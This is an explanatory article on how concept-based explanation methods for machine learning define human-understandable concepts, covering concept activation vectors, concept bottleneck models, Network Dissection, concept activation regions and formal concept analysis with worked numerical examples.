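# Formal definitions of human-understandable concepts for explaining machine learning models

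## What is a concept, and why must an explanation method define it?

Concept-based explanation methods, a family within explainable artificial intelligence, describe what a machine learning model does in terms of categories and properties that people already use, such as "striped", "bone spur" or "lays eggs". Researchers call these concepts. Most other explanation methods score a model's raw inputs, for example by highlighting the pixels that influenced a prediction most. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025), a survey of papers from 2017 to July 2023, gives the usual objection that a highlighted region shows where the influence came from but leaves a non-expert to guess whether its colour, texture or shape mattered.

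In the standard example, an image classifier labels some photographs "zebra", and a user wants to know whether stripes influenced the label. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for testing this. The user collects photographs of striped things and adds random photographs for contrast. In some experiments the collection held only 30 images from a search engine. The method returns a number between 0 and 1 that measures how consistently "striped" pushed the network towards "zebra".

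Suppose the number comes out high. "Striped mattered" then sounds like a finding, but as it stands nobody could check it.

First, the explanation "striped mattered" leaves open which inputs count as striped. A zebra does, but it is unclear whether a pinstriped suit or a ploughed field does. Pinstripes do come up in practice. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their closeness to a concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. Two people who draw the boundary differently can both accept the explanation and believe different things about the model.

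An explanation method must also specify which part of the model encodes the concept. A large network contains millions of numbers, and the claim is about some of them. Unless the method identifies those numbers, no one can measure them or alter them to see whether the prediction changes.

The remaining question is understandability, or why a person can grasp what the method has picked out. A method might exactly specify a set of images and a location in the network, yet people who look through the images might find nothing they have in common. Calling the concept "striped" would then be a guess. A definition of "concept" for an explanation method has to settle membership, location and understandability, and most existing definitions settle only some of them.

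### Neurons, layers and activations

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, stacked in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the sum through a fixed function and outputs one number, its activation. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the network's prediction errors. For any one image, the activations of a layer form a vector, so a layer with 500 neurons turns every image into a point in a 500-dimensional space. Kim and colleagues represent "striped" by a direction in the space of one chosen layer. This direction, called a concept activation vector, differs from layer to layer.

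Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, write membership and location as two separate functions. A concept is a function c that takes an input x and returns a number from 0 to 1: 0 for absent, 1 for present, and the values between for graded cases. To locate the concept, they cut the model at a chosen layer. The part before the cut, h, turns the input into an activation vector h(x). The part after it, g, turns that vector into the prediction, so the whole model is g(h(x)). A concept extractor e also takes the activation vector and returns a number from 0 to 1. The search for the concept at that layer succeeds to the extent that

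e(h(x)) ≈ c(x)

for the inputs in question. If a user rates a pinstriped suit 0.3 for "striped" and the extractor returns 0.9, the two have come apart on that input. Understandability has no symbol in this notation. Any function from images to numbers between 0 and 1 qualifies as a concept, including one that no person could describe.

Even a close match between the two functions may not show that the model uses the concept to make its prediction. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) sets two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept. The part must activate when the model receives instances of the concept, and removing or manipulating the part must change the role that the concept plays in the prediction. A group of neurons that tracked stripes perfectly would meet only the first condition if the "zebra" output depended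 on the grass in the background rather than the stripes.

Freiesleben concluded that single neurons often do badly on both. Later reviews are consistent with this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons that respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. By the time of *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024), the standard way to represent a concept was a vector with a weight for each of many neurons.

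### Finding a concept, or building it in

The zebra method works on an already trained model, which may not represent the concept. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead describes how to train a model to use chosen concepts. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its output from those predictions alone. To build one, Koh and colleagues resized one layer of an ordinary network so that it had one neuron per concept, and added a penalty during training for every mismatch between a neuron and the human label for its concept.

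One model for knee x-rays uses ten clinical variables as its concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and computes the severity of arthritis from them. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image, they can correct that value and the model will recompute the severity.

The restriction had little effect on accuracy in their tests. On the x-rays, the best bottleneck models predicted the severity grade with a slightly lower root mean square error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% and the ordinary network 17.5%. After training the ordinary network, Koh and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on its activations to predict bird attributes such as wing colour. This classifier got 9.3% of the attribute labels wrong, compared with about 3% for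 the bottleneck models. So a trained network may not represent a concept in a form that a simple method can read, even when the concept is obvious to birdwatchers.

Poeta and colleagues point out that explanation after training is the only option for a model that nobody may alter, but that it does not guarantee that the model uses the concept at all. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes intermediate methods, which convert a layer of a trained network into a bottleneck using a small set of labelled examples.

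Even in a bottleneck model, where someone has assigned a given neuron to stand for "bone spur", the concept's location is less certain than it appears. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu (2021) applied after-training explanation methods to bottleneck models and found that their concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Lee and colleagues list a related criticism, known as leakage, that the concept neurons together learn to encode other information that helps accuracy.

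Later designs have not removed the problem. Concept embedding models, a newer variant that Barez and colleagues discuss, represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. This recovers accuracy but also lets uninterpretable information into the bottleneck. Human labels set the training target only on the training images, and a network can match them for the wrong reasons. Margeloiu's result makes it hard to accept the claim in *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) that bottleneck models trained on human labels always align with a human-defined representation.

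### Extension and intension

Logicians and philosophers distinguish a concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, from its intension, the condition by which it applies to them. A definition can supply either one. In Freiesleben's examples, one can define "metro" extensionally, by pointing to every metro system on earth, or "tree" intensionally, by listing conditions such as having a stem, growing roots and consisting of wood.

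Two different concepts can have the same extension, meaning that they are true of the same objects. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) gives a small table of five objects and marks which descriptions are true of each. "Zero" and "even" are true of exactly the same two objects. The table alone gives no reason to distinguish these concepts, but adding a numeral 2 would, because 2 is even but not zero. Adding objects would not help in an older example from philosophy, in which ancient Babylonian astronomers had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star, and both referred to Venus.

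Different concepts can also fit the same labels in real training data. Koh and colleagues found the attribute labels for their birds noisy and cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, they gave every crow that label. After this step, "has black wings" and "belongs to one of a given list of species" apply to the same training photographs. The labels alone do not establish which concept the trainers meant, and the two would give different answers for an input such as a crow with pale wings. The x-ray labels do not have this defect, because radiologists assessed each image separately.

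An intension would settle the case of the crow with pale wings, but Freiesleben notes that it requires further, more basic concepts. If we define "tree" by stem, roots and wood, we then have to define "stem", "roots" and "wood". The chain of definitions has to stop somewhere, and for a system that takes in pixels it will usually stop at examples.

### How people's own concepts work

To capture the concepts people use, it helps to know what those concepts are like. *Concepts* (Shea, 2024) reviews the main answers from psychology. On the classical view, a concept is a definition, a list of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For example, a bachelor is an unmarried, eligible, male human. Anyone who meets all four conditions is a bachelor, and dropping any one of them would include non-bachelors.

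The prototype view, which Eleanor Rosch developed in the 1970s, replaces the strict conditions with properties that members typically have. For example, birds typically fly, but a penguin still counts as an atypical bird because it has enough of the other properties. On the exemplar view, people remember a few instances, such as a metal spoon and a wooden spoon, and classify a new object by its similarity to them.

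The classical view is the easiest to formalise. Each condition is a test that returns yes or no, and the concept applies when every test returns yes. A machine can run these tests and combine concepts without further input, since the things that are both pets and fish are the overlap of two sets. The other views need extra decisions. Somebody has to choose the properties, their weights and the score at which membership begins for a prototype, or the stored cases and a measure of similarity for exemplars. Prototypes and exemplars are also harder to combine. The typical pet is something like a dog and the typical fish something like a salmon, but the typical pet fish is more like a goldfish, which can't be derived from the other two in any simple way.

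The classical view fits everyday categories worst. Satisfying definitions are hard to find for all but a few concepts, and Shea reports that the experimental evidence goes against definitions playing any role in how people categorise. People sort atypical members of a category more slowly than typical ones and make more mistakes with them. A list of necessary and sufficient conditions gives no reason to expect this, since a penguin meets the definition of "bird" as fully as a robin does.

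Psychologists have mostly stopped trying to explain all concepts with a single structure. They now accept that people use prototypes, exemplars and theoretical knowledge, such as the knowledge that leads children to insist that a skunk that comes to look and act like a cat is still a skunk. People use different structures on different occasions, even for the same subject matter. A formal definition that fixes one structure therefore leaves out part of how people use the word.

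People also misapply their own concepts. On the account Shea presents, someone who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles is thinking about the same disease as a doctor but is wrong about it. A set of labels records how people applied a concept, including their errors.

### What the literature calls a concept

Researchers who explain models have not agreed on a definition of a concept. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues (2019) wrote that a precise definition "is not easy" and listed desirable properties instead: examples of a concept should be meaningful on their own, should resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts, and should matter for the prediction. Six years later, Poeta and colleagues still found the term "defined in very different ways" and sorted the definitions into four kinds. The table compares their descriptions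 of these kinds, with their examples for a bird classifier, to the three requirements.

| Kind of concept | Membership | Location | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic ("beak") | Human labels | Sought in a trained model, or assigned during training | People chose the concept in advance |
| Unsupervised concept basis (a cluster of green birds) | Belonging to a cluster of similar samples | The model's activation space | Somebody has to inspect the cluster and make sense of it |
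| Prototype (the pattern of a hooked beak) | Similarity to a training sample or a part of one | The network's weights | A person looks at the sample |
| Textual ("a bird with bright feathers") | Match with a numerical version of the phrase | A layer in a model built for the purpose | A person reads the phrase |

The word "prototype" in the table can be confusing because, in this literature, it means an actual training sample or a piece of one, which is closer to what psychologists call an exemplar.

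Other reviews classify concepts differently. Lee and colleagues distinguish three definitions of a concept, as a notion that natural language can describe, as a meaningful region of an image, and as a logical predicate with fixed relations to other predicates. They consider the logical definition underexplored in this field. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) divides concepts into just two classes, textual and visual.

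Definitions of a concept disagree most sharply over whether it has to be understandable. For Barez and colleagues, a concept is a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, and it need not have a natural human description. Freiesleben reserves the term "human concept" for one that at least one person uses and can communicate about effectively. The user study for *FaCT* (2025), a method that traces a network's decisions to concepts, used a different standard. Its instructions included, as an example of an interpretable concept, a pattern that is easy to see but hard to put into words. Participants rated 46 collections of images for how interpretable and consistent the concept was. Barbiero and colleagues add that interpretability depends on the user, which seems right for a concept like "joint space narrowing" that a radiologist has and most patients do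 not.

Poeta and colleagues propose one definition broad enough to cover all four of their kinds of concept. They take it from formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that pairs a set of objects with the attributes those objects share. The definition is this broad because it leaves open what counts as an attribute, so someone has to decide that before applying it to, for example, a photograph of a zebra.

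## Can a set of examples define a concept?

A user can point to striped things without being able to say which attributes make them striped, and some widely used software requires only such examples to define a concept. Captum, a library of explanation methods for the machine learning framework PyTorch, represents a concept as an object with three fields: an identifying number, a name such as "striped", and an iterator that supplies the example images in batches. For text, the documentation suggests illustrating "happy" with adjectives and other words that convey happiness. The object has no field for a description or a rule, and its code does not check whether the images supplied for "striped" contain stripes.

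The explanation methods need negative examples as well as positive ones, so the full definition is a name, a finite set P of positive examples and a finite set N of negative ones. P is a sample from the concept's extension, and N is a sample of things outside it. Users can collect P by hand, take it from a labelled dataset or select it with a knowledge graph, a database of facts about how things are related. The two sets don't determine whether any other image is an example of the concept, so each method has to add its own way of extending them.

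### From examples to a direction

Kim and colleagues extend the examples with a linear classifier. Let h and g again be the parts of the network before and after a chosen layer, and let g_k be the score for one class k, here "zebra". The user computes h(x) for every image in P and N and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. Training looks for a vector v and a number b such that

v · h(x) + b > 0

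for the positive examples and below 0 for the negative ones. The boundary between the two sides is flat, and v is perpendicular to it and points towards the positive side. This v is the concept activation vector for "striped" at that layer.

To find out whether the direction matters for zebras, Kim and colleagues calculate how the zebra score of a photograph would change if its activations moved a tiny distance ε along v. This rate of change is a directional derivative:

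S(x) = lim(ε→0) [g_k(h(x) + εv) − g_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v

The gradient ∇g_k lists how fast the score rises with each neuron's activation. The final result, the TCAV ("testing with concept activation vectors") score, is the share of zebra photographs for which S(x) is above 0.

Suppose the layer has only two neurons. Two striped photographs produce the activations (6, 2) and (3, 6), and two random photographs produce (3, 0) and (0, 4). The straight line that leaves the widest gap between the groups is 4a + 3b = 21, where a and b are the two activations. The direction perpendicular to it, scaled to length 1, is v = (0.8, 0.6). If the gradient for zebra photograph A is (2, 1), its sensitivity is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2.

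If we keep the striped photographs but draw two other random ones, with activations (4.5, 0) and (0, 3), the widest gap lies in the direction (0.6, 0.8), about 16 degrees from the old direction.

| Zebra photograph | Gradient | S(x) with the first negatives | S(x) with the second negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| B | (0, 2) | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| C | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| D | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | −0.4 |
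| TCAV score | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

A score of 0.75 suggests that stripes make the network more likely to predict "zebra", while 0.5 means they have no consistent effect. Both columns use the same network and striped photographs, and only the negative examples differ.

Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with many batches of random images, typically 500, and discard a concept unless a t-test shows that its scores differ from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed high scores that the concept "dotted" had received for zebras.

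They also tested TCAV in a case where they could check its answers. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each network relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely matched this reliance, so example sets can pick out the intended concept when the experimenter controls what varies.

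### Matching labelled pixels to single neurons

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) also defined concepts by examples, but looked for each concept in a single neuron. They merged several labelled image collections into one dataset, Broden, with 1,197 concepts, each an English word with at least ten sample images. For most concepts the labels mark individual pixels, so the extension of "leg" is a set of pixels rather than a set of photographs. A black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

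In the image networks they studied, a neuron repeats its computation across the image and outputs a coarse grid of activations. For each neuron, Bau and colleagues find the threshold that only 0.5% of its activations exceed over the whole dataset. They enlarge the grid to the size of the image and mark every pixel where the activation reaches the threshold. They then compare the marked pixels with the human labels by intersection over union:

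IoU = pixels in both masks / pixels in at least one mask

The method adds up the shared pixels and the total pixels covered over all the relevant images before dividing. Suppose that people labelled 60 pixels as "lamp" in one photograph and the neuron marked 40, with 30 in common. In a second photograph, people labelled 40 pixels and the neuron marked 10 different ones. Across both photographs, the masks share 30 pixels and together cover 70 + 50 = 120, so the IoU is 30/120 = 0.25.

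Bau and colleagues count a neuron as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04, and name the neuron after its highest-scoring concept. This threshold is low enough that, in the lamp example, a neuron would pass with six shared pixels, leaving 94 of the 100 lamp pixels outside its mask. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks. This supports using the method to compare networks more than it supports any single label.

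To test the labels, Bau and colleagues took the neurons that people could interpret in a network trained to recognise places, and showed human raters the image patches that activated each one most. The raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth, compared with 82% and 91% of labels written by people. The method labelled one neuron "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines". Both labels fit a pedestrian crossing, but only the second fits a window blind. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the method is only as good as its dataset, since a neuron that detects a familiar concept missing from Broden will score badly.

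However, single neurons can match more concepts than random mixtures of neurons do. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of a 256-neuron layer, so that each new unit was a weighted mixture of the old neurons, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. The rotation did not reduce the network's accuracy, because the next layer could undo it. Later methods nevertheless use combinations of neurons.

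### Concepts that form several clusters

A concept activation vector exists only if a flat boundary can separate the positive examples from the negative ones, at least roughly. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) argues that there is no reason to expect this, because nobody trained the network to separate the concept. Its example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Suppose tigers produce activations near (0, 0), zebras near (2, 2), lions near (2, 0) and cows near (0, 2). A straight line can separate any two of the animals. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them from lions and cows.

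Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore replaced the assumption that a concept has a single direction, a version of what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, with a weaker one. They require only that activations close to each other in a crowded part of the space agree on whether the concept is present. A kernel κ measures closeness, and returns a larger number for closer vectors. The concept density at an activation vector z is

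ρ(z) = (average of κ(z, h(p)) over p in P) − (average of κ(z, h(n)) over n in N)

With one example per animal and κ equal to exp(−d²), where d is the distance, the density is about 0.48 at the zebra corner and −0.48 at the lion corner. Computing this for every new image means comparing it with every example, so Crabbé and van der Schaar train a support vector classifier with the same kernel, which needs only some of them. The part of the activation space that this classifier assigns to the concept is the concept activation region, R. Their counterpart to the TCAV score is the share of a class that falls inside it:

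TCAR = (number of class-k images with h(x) in R) / (number of class-k images)

The experiments compared TCAR and TCAV scores on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and bird images, using 200 positive and 200 negative examples per concept. The region classifiers recognised concepts in new inputs more accurately than the linear ones, especially in later layers. TCAR scores also agreed better with the proportion of each class that humans had labelled as having the concept, with correlations of 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 on the three datasets, against 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. For example, TCAV scores suggested that the model associated American crows, which are black, with yellow wings.

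The comparison makes TCAR look better than it should. TCAR's formula contains h but not g, so it measures whether the concept is present in the activations, not whether the prediction depends on the concept. TCAV attempts to measure that dependence, and a network could depend heavily on a feature that few members of a class have. The stronger evidence for regions is that they classify new inputs more accurately, because this directly tests how well they generalize from the examples.

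Regions also take longer to compute. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that computing time grows with the square of the number of random examples for regions, but in proportion to that number for the linear methods.

### What the examples leave open

Suppose a user has 100 photographs and has sorted 60 of them into striped and not striped. Each of the other 40 could go either way, so 2⁴⁰ extensions, about a trillion, are consistent with the labels. Most of these have no name, but some are ordinary concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar mention zebras as positive examples of stripes and cows as negative ones. Those pictures fit "striped", but they also fit "zebra" and "wild animal". Adding a tiger to the positives rules out "zebra", and adding a lion to the negatives rules out "wild animal". "Striped animal" still fits, but adding a striped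 shirt to the positives would rule it out.

A finite list of examples always fits more than one concept, so the examples alone cannot determine which one is meant. In these methods, the result also depends partly on the classifier, which can draw only certain boundaries, and partly on the network under study, which determines which images lie close together. In the notation of Kůr and colleagues, the user specifies the concept c only on the examples, and the extractor e determines it for all other inputs. The same photographs can therefore define different extensions in two networks, or in two layers of one network. This is awkward for a definition meant to provide a standard for judging the network.

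Negative examples can make a concept's meaning more specific. Kim and colleagues suggest training "striped" against dotted and meshed textures instead of random photographs, so that the vector represents what distinguishes stripes from other patterns. With random negatives, the vector could also reflect the difference between patterned and plain surfaces. They recommend these relative vectors for similar concepts, such as brown and black hair.

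Choosing negatives well does not help if two properties always occur together. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes a test by Goyal and colleagues in which all vertical lines were red and all horizontal lines were green. The TCAV score for colour was high even where the network had learned to use the orientation of the lines. Goyal and colleagues proposed generating two versions of each image, one with the concept and one without, and taking the difference between the average predictions for each version. This method needs more than a collection of examples, because it requires a way to change the colour of a line and nothing else.

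### How stable are the vectors?

Most users take random photographs as negative examples because they are easy to collect, and each new sample changes the vector slightly. Wenkmann and Garreau describe a user who gets a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They held the positive examples fixed, varied the number of random ones from 10 to 300, and measured how much the resulting vectors differed. The variance was roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. They proved this under technical assumptions and observed it in models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text.

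By contrast, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant in most of their settings as they added random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this mainly to inputs such as photograph C in the table above, whose sensitivity is close to 0. A tiny change in the vector can switch such an input from counting fully for the concept to counting fully against it. They recommend a single large sample to users who need a stable vector, and an average over many smaller samples to users who need a stable score.

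Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, dispute the advice to split the sample, because smaller samples make each vector noisier. They propose using all the random examples to compute one vector and changing the score. Each input contributes Φ(αS(x)) instead of a vote of 0 or 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at 0, and α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 1, the two columns of the worked example give 0.65 and 0.67 instead of 0.75 and 0.5. Assuming normally distributed sensitivities, Schnoor and colleagues derive a value of α for which one vector gives the same average score as the split sample, with no more variance. Users who keep the original votes still have a reason to split, because when Wenkmann and Garreau divided 2,000 random images into more runs, they measured less variance.

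A stable vector can still represent the wrong concept, for reasons unrelated to sample size. As the number of random examples grows, the vector approaches a limit that depends on the positive examples and on the collection the random ones come from. If every positive example is a zebra, adding random photographs will give a more stable vector for something like "zebra", even if a different concept was intended. Wenkmann and Garreau also cite 2025 work by Nicolson and colleagues, who found that the vector for a concept can change with the concept's position in the image and can mix in related concepts.

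### Changing the probe dataset

Researchers often take all their examples, positive and negative, from one probe dataset, a collection of images with concept labels. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of changing the probe dataset while keeping the same network, which classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They used two parts of Broden as probe datasets, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), both with labels for objects and their parts.

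The first test used a simple method that gives each concept a weight, chosen so that the labelled concepts in an image predict the network's output. The main concepts for a hockey arena included "grandstand", "goal" and "ice-rink" with ADE20k, but were "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. The explanation for a cornfield included "field" and "plant" with ADE20k, and "tire" and "dog" with Pascal.

Network Dissection was also sensitive to the change of dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons with each dataset, and 60 received very different names. One was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The concept from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which suggests that these neurons were not usually responding to both concepts.

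For concept activation vectors, they trained two vectors for each of 32 concepts, each on a different dataset, and compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was about 0.08. By comparison, the two vectors in the worked example have a similarity of 0.96, and even that difference was enough to change the score from 0.75 to 0.5. Yet each trained vector recognised its concept well within its own dataset. For example, both vectors for "rock" ranked images with rocks well above images without them, although their similarity was slightly negative.

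Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the datasets differ too much in what they depict. For example, dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20k images. Some of the difference between the two vectors may instead come from the classifiers, since a linear classifier fits noise in the activations as well as the concept, so low similarity alone does not prove that the vectors represent different things. But the neurons' names, which do not depend on a trained classifier, also changed between datasets. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit that few datasets have the necessary labels.

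### Concepts that are hard to learn, and too many of them

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network recognises the bed first. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this, and compared how easily simple classifiers could learn the concepts with how well models recognised the classes. They scored both by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common categories comparable. The concepts scored lower, with a median of 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scenes. For a standard set of bird photographs, the median was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species.

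Ramaswamy and colleagues used linear classifiers to compare how hard scenes and the concepts used to explain them are to learn, with lower scores meaning harder. An existing method explained "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, by "toilet" (39.9%), "shower" (18.8%), "countertop" (12.6%), "bathtub" (11.1%) and "screen door" (9.6%). For all ten scenes they checked, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the scene. They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. But because their classifiers were linear, a concept spread over several clusters, like the stripes of tigers and zebras, would look harder to learn than it was for the network.

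They also asked how many concepts people can handle. Network Dissection uses all 1,197 in Broden, and the bottleneck model for birds uses 112. To test this, they recruited 125 people online, most with little knowledge of machine learning, and divided them into four groups. Three groups had to say which of 8, 16 or 32 concepts were present in a photograph and then guess which of four classes the network had predicted. The fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

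| Explanation | Concepts present that people recognised | Correct guesses of the prediction | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images only | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

When participants chose among explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, knowing how many predictions each explained correctly, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose 32 as an upper limit. This limit reflects people's preferences more than their abilities, because they guessed about as well with 32 concepts as with 8. The group that saw only example images did nearly as well as the others and took less time. Individual results varied widely in every group, so differences of a few percentage points between groups mean little.

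### Concepts that people can show but not describe

The main argument for defining concepts by examples is that the user does not need a definition in words. A concept activation vector is computed from the example images, so renaming "striped" to "concept 17" would not change it. A doctor who can recognise a certain look in a scan, but can't say what it consists of, can still collect thirty scans that have it and thirty that do not. A method that starts from a list of attributes or a written phrase could not be used for this concept.

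Kim and colleagues make the more modest claim that examples let people without expertise in machine learning define concepts and refine them as they test ideas about a model. In one of their studies, the model graded an eye disease caused by diabetes on a five-point scale. The concepts were signs that doctors look for, and the model's training labels did not have to include them. For the mild grade, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the model did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would like to tell the model to give this aneurysm less weight.

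A user can check what a set of examples has picked out by ranking pictures by their closeness to the concept's vector. One such ranking put pinstripes first for "CEO". When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of neckties for "model women", the top three showed women wearing neckties. If the top pictures have the wrong thing in common, the user can refine the concept by changing the examples and training the vector again.

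This check requires someone who already knows the intended concept. Another doctor who receives the thirty scans has to work out what they share, and may choose a different feature that fits them equally well. To rule that out, the first doctor would have to record which attributes each scan has, including the ones that don't matter.

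## How does formal concept analysis define a concept?

Formal concept analysis uses fixed rules to derive concepts from a table of objects and their attributes. For example, a table of thirty medical scans would have a row for each scan, a column for each attribute, and a cross wherever a scan has the attribute. Rudolf Wille, a mathematician in Darmstadt, founded the theory in the early 1980s. He built it on lattice theory, a branch of mathematics about ordered structures that Garrett Birkhoff and others had developed in the 1930s. Formal logic had come to treat a concept as only its extension (the objects it applies to). Wille wanted a definition that also included its intension (the attributes that characterize those objects) and that people outside mathematics could use.

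### From a table to formal concepts

The technical name for the table is a formal context, written (G, M, I). G is a set of objects, M is a set of attributes, and I is the set of pairs (g, m) in which object g has attribute m. Here is a small one:

| | Lays eggs | Flies | Feathers | Warm-blooded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | × | × | × | × |
| Penguin | × | | × | × |
| Bat | | × | | × |
| Salmon | × | | | |

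Wille's definition uses two operations, the derivation operators. For a set of objects A, the first returns the attributes that all of them share:

A′ = {m in M : every g in A has m}

For a set of attributes B, the second returns the objects that have all of them:

B′ = {g in G : g has every m in B}

The penguin and the bat share only one attribute, so {penguin, bat}′ = {warm-blooded}. Applying the second operation to {warm-blooded} gives {sparrow, penguin, bat}, which includes the sparrow because it is also warm-blooded. For a set of objects A, the result of applying both operations is written A″ and called the closure of A. A set is closed if the two operations add nothing to it. The closure of a set of attributes is defined in the same way.

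A formal concept is a pair (A, B) such that A′ = B and B′ = A. The set of objects A is its extent and the set of attributes B is its intent, corresponding to extension and intension. Every object in the extent has every attribute in the intent, no other object has all of those attributes, and no other attribute is shared by every object in the extent.

We can find all the formal concepts of the animal table by collecting the intents. Each row is an intent, and so is the set of attributes that several rows share. The four rows give four intents, the penguin and bat rows share only "warm-blooded", which is a fifth, and the bat and salmon rows share nothing, so the empty set is a sixth. No other combination of rows gives a new intent.

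| Extent | Intent | A possible name |
|---|---|---|
| Sparrow, penguin, bat, salmon | (none) | Animal |
| Sparrow, penguin, salmon | Lays eggs | Egg-layer |
| Sparrow, penguin, bat | Warm-blooded | Warm-blooded animal |
| Sparrow, penguin | Lays eggs, feathers, warm-blooded | Bird |
| Sparrow, bat | Flies, warm-blooded | Warm-blooded flier |
| Sparrow | All four | Flying bird |

The names in the last column are a reader's guesses. The theory supplies only the pairs.

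Within the table, each formal concept is a classical definition, so it has the weaknesses of the classical view. For example, a newly hatched sparrow without feathers wouldn't belong to the fourth concept.

Formal concepts come in an order from specific to general:

(A₁, B₁) ≤ (A₂, B₂) if A₁ is a subset of A₂

This is the same as requiring B₂ to be a subset of B₁, because a concept with more attributes covers fewer objects. For example, "bird" is below both "egg-layer" and "warm-blooded animal". Intersecting the intents of any two formal concepts gives their closest common generalisation. "Bird" and "warm-blooded flier" share only the attribute "warm-blooded", so their generalisation is "warm-blooded animal". Intersecting the extents of the same two concepts gives their closest common specialisation, which contains only the sparrow. An order is a lattice if every pair has a closest common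 generalisation and a closest common specialisation, so the formal concepts of a context form a lattice, called its concept lattice.

### Closure, implications and the platypus

The set {lays eggs, warm-blooded} is not the intent of any of the six concepts, because the only animals in the table with both attributes, the sparrow and the penguin, also share feathers. The closure of the set is therefore {lays eggs, feathers, warm-blooded}, which is the intent of "bird".

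A platypus would distinguish them. It lays eggs and is warm-blooded, but it has no feathers and does not fly. Once it has a row, three animals share "lays eggs" and "warm-blooded" and nothing else, so the pair

({sparrow, penguin, platypus}, {lays eggs, warm-blooded})

becomes a seventh formal concept. The other six intents stay as they were, though the platypus joins the extents of the three most general ones.

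The same facts can take the form of rules. An attribute implication B → C holds in a context if every object with all the attributes in B also has all those in C. Three implications of the original table are enough to derive all the others:

- flies → warm-blooded
- feathers → lays eggs, warm-blooded
- lays eggs, warm-blooded → feathers

The rules also determine the intents. Of the 16 subsets of the four attributes, six satisfy every rule, and these are the intents. The platypus is a counterexample to the third rule, but a weaker rule still holds, that a warm-blooded animal has feathers if it lays eggs and flies.

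An implication that holds in the table may be false in the world. For example, "flies → warm-blooded" holds only because the table contains no insects. In a procedure called attribute exploration, a program proposes an implication that holds so far, and an expert either accepts it or names a counterexample, such as a housefly, which then gets its own row. This is an advantage over a collection of example images, where users have to notice for themselves that the examples fit an unintended concept. However, the expert has to know a counterexample and can only use attributes that already have a column.

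### Exact, but relative to the table

Given a formal context, a computer can check whether any pair is a formal concept, and people who apply the definition correctly will agree on the answer, though they may disagree about which table to use as the context.

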